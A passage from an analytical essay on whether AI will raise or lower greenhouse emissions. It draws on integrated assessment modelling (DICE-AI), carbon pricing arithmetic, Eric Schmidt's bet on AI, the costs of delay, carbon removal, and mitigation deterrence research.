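Economic growth could matter more than any of these effects. DICE, William Nordhaus's climate model, links the world economy to the climate: production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming damages production. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added an AI industry to it and called the result DICE-AI. In their model,

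emissions = (1 − μ) × (1 − Ω) × (σ × K + σ_AI × K_AI)

K is the value of the world's ordinary machines and buildings, and K_AI is the value of its AI equipment. Each has its own σ, the amount of CO2 that a dollar's worth causes per year, which is higher for AI. Ω is the share of emissions that uses of AI avoid for free, and μ is the share that climate policy removes at a cost.

For example, $400 trillion of ordinary capital at 0.1 kilograms of CO2 per dollar causes 40 GtCO2 of emissions, and $1 trillion of AI capital at 0.23 kilograms per dollar adds 0.23 GtCO2. Suppose AI makes the economy richer, so that ordinary capital grows by 10% while AI capital grows tenfold. Emissions would then reach 46.3 GtCO2 unless AI's uses cut them, and Ω would have to be about 13% just to bring them back to 40.23 GtCO2.

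Ye and colleagues compared a future without an AI boom to two futures with one. In the modest boom, AI affects growth about as much as computers and the internet did, while in the other its effect resembles that of the Industrial Revolution. Under weak climate policy, the carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises 2.5% a year to about $43 in 2100.

| | No AI boom | Modest boom | Like the Industrial Revolution |
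|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person, 2100 | 1.8% a year | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |
| Emissions in 2100, weak policy | 61.8 GtCO2 | 76.2 GtCO2 | 111.1 GtCO2 |
| Warming in 2100, weak policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Warming in 2100, carbon price that maximises welfare | 2.6°C | 2.8°C | 3.3°C |
| Carbon price in 2050 needed to stay below 2°C | $222 | $226 | $677 |

Under weak policy, a modest AI boom adds 0.1°C of warming, and one on the scale of the Industrial Revolution adds 0.8°C. These results already assume that AI saves 3 GtCO2 in 2035, which is between the IEA's estimate and that of Stern and colleagues. To cancel the increase, AI's uses would have to cut the world's carbon intensity by about 28% in the modest case and 90% in the other. Gates estimates that electricity produces 28% of global emissions, so offsetting even the modest boom would take a cut about as large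 as eliminating all emissions from the world's power supply.

The higher case warrants some scepticism. Ye and colleagues attribute 40.4 GtCO2 of its emissions in 2100 to computing, which is more than all of today's fossil emissions. To emit that much, an economy that rich would have to run an enormous computing industry on fairly dirty power for the rest of the century. Ye and colleagues chose the case by analogy with past industrial revolutions because hardly any direct evidence exists.

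Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk, head of the consultancy Koru Labs, reached a similar conclusion with a different climate simulator, En-ROADS. They found that AI's own emissions would add about 0.1°C of warming by 2100, and that warming would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C if AI eventually made the world economy 25% larger.

The IEA estimates that growth from AI would raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. This is smaller than DICE-AI's estimate, partly because the agency thinks AI will mostly help knowledge-based services in rich countries, where extra output needs relatively little energy. The two estimates don't conflict much, since DICE-AI's largest effects come decades later. But a boom like the industrial explosion, with output doubling every year, would have far larger effects than either estimates.

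### A rough balance for 2035

Nobody has put all of these effects into one estimate. Combining the separate ones gives a rough idea of the total.

| Effect of AI in 2035 | Change in emissions (GtCO2 a year) |
|---|---|
| Existing tools that save energy, if nearly everyone adopts them (IEA) | −1.4 |
| Computing (IEA, and the higher total implied by Allianz) | +0.35 to +0.65 |
| Cheaper fossil fuels, after subtracting AI's help for renewables (Alpine and co-authors) | +0.5 to +1.8 |
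| Faster economic growth (IEA's 1% to 4%, at today's emissions per unit of energy) | +0.4 to +1.5 |
| Total | −0.2 to +2.6 |

The rows overlap a little, because cheaper energy is one reason the economy grows. With the larger savings that Stern and colleagues estimate, the total ranges from a cut of about 4 GtCO2 to a rise of 0.8 GtCO2, so it isn't clear whether AI would raise or lower emissions.

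Uses of AI that cut emissions need more support than uses that raise them, because oil companies already profit from AI and have a strong incentive to use more of it. Without new policies, emissions seem more likely to rise than fall over the next decade.

### The missing breakthroughs

None of these numbers includes the cheaper reactors, fuels and batteries that optimists expect AI to discover. Alpine and her co-authors didn't try to model breakthroughs such as fusion or long-duration storage. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised them, told Axios that he didn't know how anyone could. In DICE-AI, carbon per dollar of capital falls at a fixed pace, and AI doesn't make it cheaper for governments and companies to cut emissions. Optimists can therefore reject both models' conclusion without disputing their arithmetic.

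In one test that comes closer to the optimists' case, Sterman assumed that AI had found a way to halve the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster and replaced many coal and gas plants, but it also replaced wind and solar farms that companies would otherwise have built, and the climate benefit was negligible.

This is a useful warning about electricity, where cheap clean options already exist, but it doesn't settle the question for steel, jet fuel or fertiliser, where a new process would mostly replace a dirty one.

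Sterman also objects that emissions cuts that arrive years from now cannot restore the forests that burn or the ice that melts in the meantime. The extra warming from waiting is small, though. By UNEP's ratio of 0.1°C for every five years of emissions, an extra 2.6 GtCO2 a year for ten years would add a little over 0.01°C. If AI brought forward a lasting decline in emissions by one year, that would more than offset this warming. The larger danger is that the breakthroughs never come, and the gas plants and oil fields that companies built while waiting for them keep running for decades.

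### What a carbon price would change

A carbon price would do little to shrink AI itself. A one-gigawatt data centre costs roughly $50 billion to build and fill with chips, or about $10 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. If it ran entirely on gas power, a price of $100 a tonne would add about $400 million a year, or 4%. But the price would give its owner a good reason to choose clean power wherever it was available.

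The effect on oil could be much larger. If drilling accounts for $30 of the $60 it costs to produce a barrel from a new well, and AI cuts drilling costs by 30%, the saving is $9 a barrel. Burning that barrel releases about 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so a carbon price of $21 a tonne would cancel the saving. That price is well within the range governments already charge, but the World Bank found in 2025 that carbon prices covered only about 28% of global emissions. Buyers in countries without a carbon price would still get cheaper oil.

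A carbon price of $100 a tonne would do little to discourage travel in driverless cars. It would add about 1.6 cents per kilometre to the cost of running a petrol car, or 80 cents for a 50-kilometre commute, which is much less than the value of an hour's sleep on the way.

Carbon pricing matters most in the growth models. Under weak policy in DICE-AI, climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the modest boom and about a quarter in the larger one. The welfare-maximising carbon price cuts these shares to 3.6% and 1.1%, but warming still ends up higher than it would without AI. Ye and colleagues assume that AI helps people cope with floods and heat, which reduces the damage from each tonne emitted and so lowers the best carbon price for the next few decades.

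Only a firm limit on warming removes AI's effect on temperature. Keeping warming below 2°C in the modest boom requires almost the same carbon price in 2050 as it would without AI, but in a boom like the Industrial Revolution the price has to be three times as high.

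## Should the prospect of AI change climate policy now?

Someone can expect AI to transform clean energy and still want governments to cut emissions as fast as they can. That forecast alone doesn't justify building AI first and worrying less about climate targets. The case for doing so also depends on waiting doing little harm, later technology being able to repair the damage, and climate policy hindering AI development.

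Calls to change climate policy because of AI range from mild to strong. Brandt and Lesser (2023), executives at Google and the Boston Consulting Group, wrote in Fortune that supporting AI through policy might be "one of the most impactful climate actions we can take today". Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, went much further in October 2024.

### Eric Schmidt's bet

Schmidt told an AI summit that AI's energy needs would swamp any attempt at conservation. Asked whether AI could grow without abandoning climate goals, he answered that the world would miss them anyway because "we're not organized to do it", according to Business Insider. He said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain the technology.

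He argues that AI will need more energy than conservation can save, that the world will miss its climate goals whatever happens to AI, that AI has a good chance of solving the problem, and that constraining AI would throw away this chance.

Schmidt's claim about energy looks wrong for the next decade. The IEA expects data centres in 2030 to use electricity equal to less than 1% of the world's final energy use. That is about a quarter of the energy the agency thinks well-documented uses of AI could save by 2035. Schmidt could be right in the longer run if AI sets off an industrial explosion, but the source of the energy would then matter far more than it does now.

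He is right that the world will miss 1.5°C. He also has a point about organisation. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by Climate Action Tracker, a group that grades governments' climate plans, finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. But the amount of warming still matters after the goal is missed. The group projects 2.7°C of warming in 2100 under current policies and 1.9°C if governments keep every promise they have made, which would be a very different world.

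Poor organisation also weakens Schmidt's own bet. If the world can't organise itself to build power lines for the solar panels it already has, it may struggle to build whatever AI invents.

Eric Schmidt gave no probability that AI will solve the problem. The laboratory evidence so far supports the claim that AI speeds up research, but nobody has yet shown that an AI-discovered material has cut emissions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. That is a good reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

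The weakest part of Schmidt's argument is the choice he offers between unconstrained AI and constrained AI with the climate problem unsolved, because constraints differ greatly in how much they would slow AI. A ban on new data centres would slow it a lot, while even a carbon price of $100 a tonne would add only a few per cent to a data centre's costs. His argument is effective against a ban but hardly applies to a carbon price.

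### What ten years of waiting would cost

Warming rises almost in proportion to all the CO2 people have ever emitted, as the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) shows (the IPCC is the UN's climate science panel). The panel's central estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 GtCO2, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C, according to Eighty20's *Carbon Overload*. At the 2026 rate,

10 years × 43.3 GtCO2 = 433 GtCO2

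433 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.2°C

The likely range is 0.12°C to 0.27°C. The world can still emit 510 GtCO2 before passing 1.7°C and 1,035 GtCO2 before passing 2°C, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Emissions of 433 GtCO2 would use up about 85% of the first budget and 42% of the second.

The 433 GtCO2 is the right estimate of the extra emissions from waiting only if emissions would otherwise start falling now, and if they fall no faster after the delay than they would have without it. An optimist will reject the second condition, because they expect AI to make the later cuts faster. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that emissions could fall in a straight line to zero over 40 years without AI, and that AI doubles the yearly cut from 2037 onwards.

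| | AI doesn't help | AI doubles the pace of cuts from 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| Start cutting in 2027 | 866 GtCO2, or 0.39°C of further warming | 623 GtCO2, or 0.28°C |
| Start cutting in 2037 | 1,299 GtCO2, or 0.58°C | 866 GtCO2, or 0.39°C |

Waiting and getting the expected help from AI leads to the same warming as starting now and getting no help from AI. Of the four outcomes, only waiting and not getting that help exceeds the 2°C budget, which also allows for methane and other gases.

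In Schmidt's favor, the more powerful you expect AI to be, the less extra warming you should expect from waiting. If AI made emissions cuts six times faster from 2037, waiting would add only about 117 GtCO2, or 0.05°C. Someone nearly certain of such a spectacular breakthrough by then could reasonably call ten years of delay a small mistake. It would still be a mistake in this example, since waiting leads to more warming in every column.

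Waiting to cut emissions could save money if clean technology will be much cheaper in 2037. By then, though, governments could only remove this year's emissions from the air, not prevent them. Suppose removal will cost $100 a tonne in 30 years. At a 3% annual return, a government could set aside about $41 today to pay for removing a tonne then. By that reasoning, it should make any cut that costs less than $41 a tonne and skip the more expensive ones.

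Even this favors waiting too much, because it assumes that removal will certainly reach that price and that the warming does no harm in the meantime. The Energy Transitions Commission estimates that clean electrification could cut around 60% of emissions at little or no extra cost, so most of the cuts pass the test easily. The prospect of AI is a reason to hesitate only over the most expensive ones. Skipping the cheap ones would also slow the growth in cumulative production that makes batteries and solar panels cheaper.

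### What later technology could take back

Carbon removal has moved from the margins of climate policy towards its centre. At COP31 the discussion turned to how to bring temperatures back down, writes Lapointe (2026), in *What Will It Actually Take to Scale Carbon Dioxide Removal?*

People already remove about 2.2 GtCO2 from the air each year, nearly all of it by growing forests, according to *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026). Newer methods include biochar (a kind of charcoal that farmers dig into soil), power stations that burn plants and bury the CO2, and machines that filter CO2 from the air. Together, these newer methods still remove less CO2 in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

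The newer methods of removing carbon dioxide have been growing by 40% a year, but they would have to double every year to stay on the most ambitious path in the assessment, from about 2 million tonnes to 70 million in 2030. Existing projects and those under construction add up to about 8 million tonnes, and companies have recently built only a fifth of the capacity they planned. By 2050, removal of all kinds would need to reach 8.75 billion tonnes a year, four times today's level, Carbon Brief reports.

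Undoing the ten-year wait would also mean removing 433 GtCO2. That would take 87 years at 5 GtCO2 a year and cost $87 trillion at $200 a tonne, about three quarters of the world's annual economic output. For most removal methods, Edwards and colleagues put the upper end of the cost range above $200 a tonne.

AI could make CO2 removal much cheaper, for instance by finding a material that holds CO2 loosely enough to release it with little heat. But separating a tonne of CO2 from air physically requires at least 120 kilowatt-hours of work, and today's machines use more than ten times as much energy, mostly as heat. Removing 433 GtCO2 would take energy equal to about 20 months of the world's present electricity use at the theoretical minimum, or about 20 years of it at 1,500 kilowatt-hours a tonne.

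Carbon removal has few customers as well as few cheap machines. Edwards and colleagues report that Microsoft bought 82% of the credits from newer removal methods and has recently adjusted its pace of buying. In June, a group of companies including Google and Anthropic pledged nearly $1 billion for future removals (Hale, 2026, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*). At $200 a tonne, that would pay to remove about one hour of the world's emissions. The pledge is still useful because these companies are paying for the early, expensive units from which everyone else learns.

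Delay has already made the best available path worse. The IEA's net-zero scenario used to keep any overshoot of 1.5°C small. In the 2025 outlook, warming peaked above 1.6°C and took decades to come back down, so the IEA stopped describing the overshoot as small. The peak in the 2026 version is 1.7°C. Climate scientists doubt that the world could return from a much higher peak. Carbon removal can contribute credibly to a return below 1.5°C only if the peak stays well below 2°C, according to a summary of a UNEP report by IIASA, a research institute in Austria. In the table, if the world waits and AI doesn't help, warming from CO2 alone peaks at about 2°C.

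Lowering the temperature later would not undo all the damage. The IPCC found that many changes to the ocean, the ice sheets and sea level are irreversible for centuries to millennia, according to IISD's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021). How much later technology could save depends on how quickly each thing is lost. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2022 that tropical coral reefs and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica all have tipping points at around 1.5°C, though the uncertainty is wide. Reefs could collapse in about ten years, and no later technology would bring back species that died out with them. The ice sheets would take thousands of years to melt completely, so cooling the planet again within decades might save most of their ice.

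*Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that UNEP thinks planting trees could lower temperatures by a tenth of a degree at most. Rob Jackson, a climate scientist at Stanford, told Borenstein that overshooting the 1.5-degree limit and then coming back below it was the world's best hope, but not at all likely.

### Does the hope of a fix weaken the will to cut?

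Social scientists use the term "mitigation deterrence" for cases where the prospect of a future technology leads people or governments to cut emissions less than they otherwise would. Nils Markusson, Duncan McLaren and colleagues developed the idea in their work on carbon removal. In a 2020 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, McLaren and Markusson traced a series of technological promises since the 1980s, from nuclear power to carbon removal, and argued that these promises had repeatedly allowed governments to put off cuts.

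McLaren (2020), in *Climatic Change*, also tried to estimate how much relying on carbon removal could undermine efforts to limit warming. Countries might count on removal that never arrives. Removal might have side effects, as when oil companies use captured CO2 to extract more oil. And governments or companies might do less because they expect somebody to remove their emissions later. This last effect applies most directly to AI, and he guessed that it could take away 17% to 27% of the emission cuts the world needs. Together, the three effects could add up to 1.4°C of warming. He called the estimate preliminary, and it is best read as an upper bound.

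William Lamb and colleagues (2020) include technological optimism in a list of twelve "discourses of climate delay", arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it now. Schmidt's bet fits two of the twelve, technological optimism and the claim that change is impossible. Some of these arguments could still be correct. Lamb also helps lead the carbon removal assessment by Edwards and colleagues, so he evidently thinks people can work on a technology without using it as an excuse for delay.

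Experiments give a mixed answer, and a weaker one than the theory suggests.

- Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) had 984 American adults read about carbon removal. Those who read about it in general, about burning plants and burying the CO2, or about filtering it from the air saw climate change as less of a threat, and this in turn went with less support for policies to cut emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives, though in some cases other effects of the reading partly offset it. Reading about reforestation didn't have this effect.
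- Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019) varied the description of geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. When they presented it as a major solution, people worried less and supported emissions cuts less. A more modest description as a partial solution did less harm.
- Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) told some of more than 650 Germans about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, then let everybody pay to offset carbon emissions. Those who had heard about the spraying paid for more, apparently because it alarmed them.
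- Talbot Andrews and colleagues (2022) had groups play a game in which they could lose money to a simulated climate disaster. Players kept contributing to prevention even after their "policymaker" had chosen geoengineering. The policymakers expected them to slack off and so avoided geoengineering, which left everyone worse off.

My guess is that AI would produce a larger effect than these technologies do, because it has a friendlier image than filling the sky with particles and its promoters describe it as a major solution. But none of the four experiments mentioned AI, and all of them tested ordinary people over a short time. Governments and companies have far more control over emissions, and they have more to gain from an excuse not to cut them.

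Dotson sees AI as already a distraction and an excuse to delay political action (quoted in Scotten, 2026, *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren't Being Counted*). He may be right, but this would be hard to show, because governments that cite AI today might have found another reason to wait without it.

### What slowing AI would cost

Optimists have a good argument against halting AI for the sake of the climate. If AI's benefits are real, a halt would delay them, and that delay would also harm the climate.

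In the example where the world starts cutting emissions in 2027 and AI doubles the pace of cuts from 2037, a moratorium that delayed AI's help until 2038 would add about 16 GtCO2 to total emissions. A year without data centres would save about 0.35 GtCO2. The moratorium would therefore raise expected emissions if AI had more than about a 2% chance of helping that much. AI may also increase emissions by making oil cheaper and speeding up economic growth. Including those effects, the moratorium could save up to 2.6 GtCO2 a year, which would raise the break-even chance to about 16%. Many reasonable people would put the chance above 2%, and some would put it above 16%.

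Climate is a fairly weak reason to slow AI, though people may have other reasons, such as safety. Still, the argument that a pause would delay clean-energy research has limits. It assumes that a year's pause in building data centres delays battery research by a year, but most data centres aren't used for such research. It also doesn't justify running a data centre on fossil fuels when clean power would cost only slightly more. In his article for Heatmap, Beebe cites a McKinsey estimate of $7 trillion in data centre investment by 2030, with 15% to 20% of it going on power. That is more than $1 trillion of energy investment, and rules about where data centres get their electricity could push a good part of it into plants the world needs anyway.

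### Choices that still matter in a century

If the boldest forecasts are right and AI can do nearly all research and physical work within twenty years, much of today's climate politics would look unimportant from 2126. Gas plants that open next year would have closed by then. An economy that doubled every year would soon have enough energy to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even with today's inefficient machines.

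Irreversible losses would still matter, most clearly the extinction of species, the loss of reefs, and deaths from heat, floods and hunger in the meantime. Rules may also have lasting effects, because making polluters pay before industry grows a thousandfold would shape that growth. Introducing the rule afterwards would mean imposing it on companies far richer than any oil producer today.

Some people who expect AI this soon think that decisions about AI will matter much more over a century than anything governments do about the climate. They may well be right. That is a reason to give AI more attention, but not to drop emissions cuts that cost little.

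If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, almost every climate policy choice will matter for longer. About 15% to 40% of the CO2 that people emit today will still be in the air in a thousand years unless somebody removes it.

### Policies that suit either future

Several policies make sense whichever forecast is right.

| Policy | If AI greatly improves clean technology | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
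| More power lines and faster permits | New technology can connect | Today's solar, wind and batteries can connect |
| Public money for test laboratories and first full-size plants | Somebody can check what AI proposes | Research on steel and jet fuel continues |
| Cheaper loans for clean energy in poorer countries | Cheap technology reaches most of the market | Sunny countries can afford solar farms |
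| Less leakage of methane | Lower peak warming before the new technology arrives | Lower peak warming |
| A cap or price on carbon | Costs little, and offsets cheaper oil | Does much of the work of cutting emissions |

Methane deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about AI. It breaks down in about twelve years, so cutting it slows warming quickly. Climate Analytics' *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary* finds that a rapid phase-out of fossil fuels and deep methane cuts could limit peak warming to 1.7°C.

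The cost of an emissions cap depends on how good the technology turns out to be. Suppose a government sets a cap for 2040 that forces companies to avoid a billion tonnes of emissions. If AI has cut the extra cost of clean products to $20 per tonne avoided, the cap costs $20 billion. If AI has not helped and the extra cost is $120 per tonne, the cap costs $120 billion. The more someone expects from AI, the less they should object to a strict 2040 cap, so the prospect of AI is a poor reason to relax it. This argument applies less to a 2030 cap, because companies would have to meet it mostly with what they can buy now. In the DICE-AI model, a carbon price also protects most of AI's economic gains from climate damage.

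The forecast should change a few decisions. A government that expects much cheaper carbon removal by 2040 should buy only a little today, to help the industry learn. Closing coal plants early is a harder decision. The Energy Transitions Commission sees phasing out old plants, especially in Asia, as the next big challenge. If AI is about to make clean power cheaper than the coal these plants burn, their owners will close them without payment, and a government that paid them to do it would have wasted the money. I would still pay for some closures, because a coal plant that keeps running while governments wait to see whether that happens emits several million tonnes of CO2 a year. A contract that pays less if clean power gets cheaper would limit the waste.
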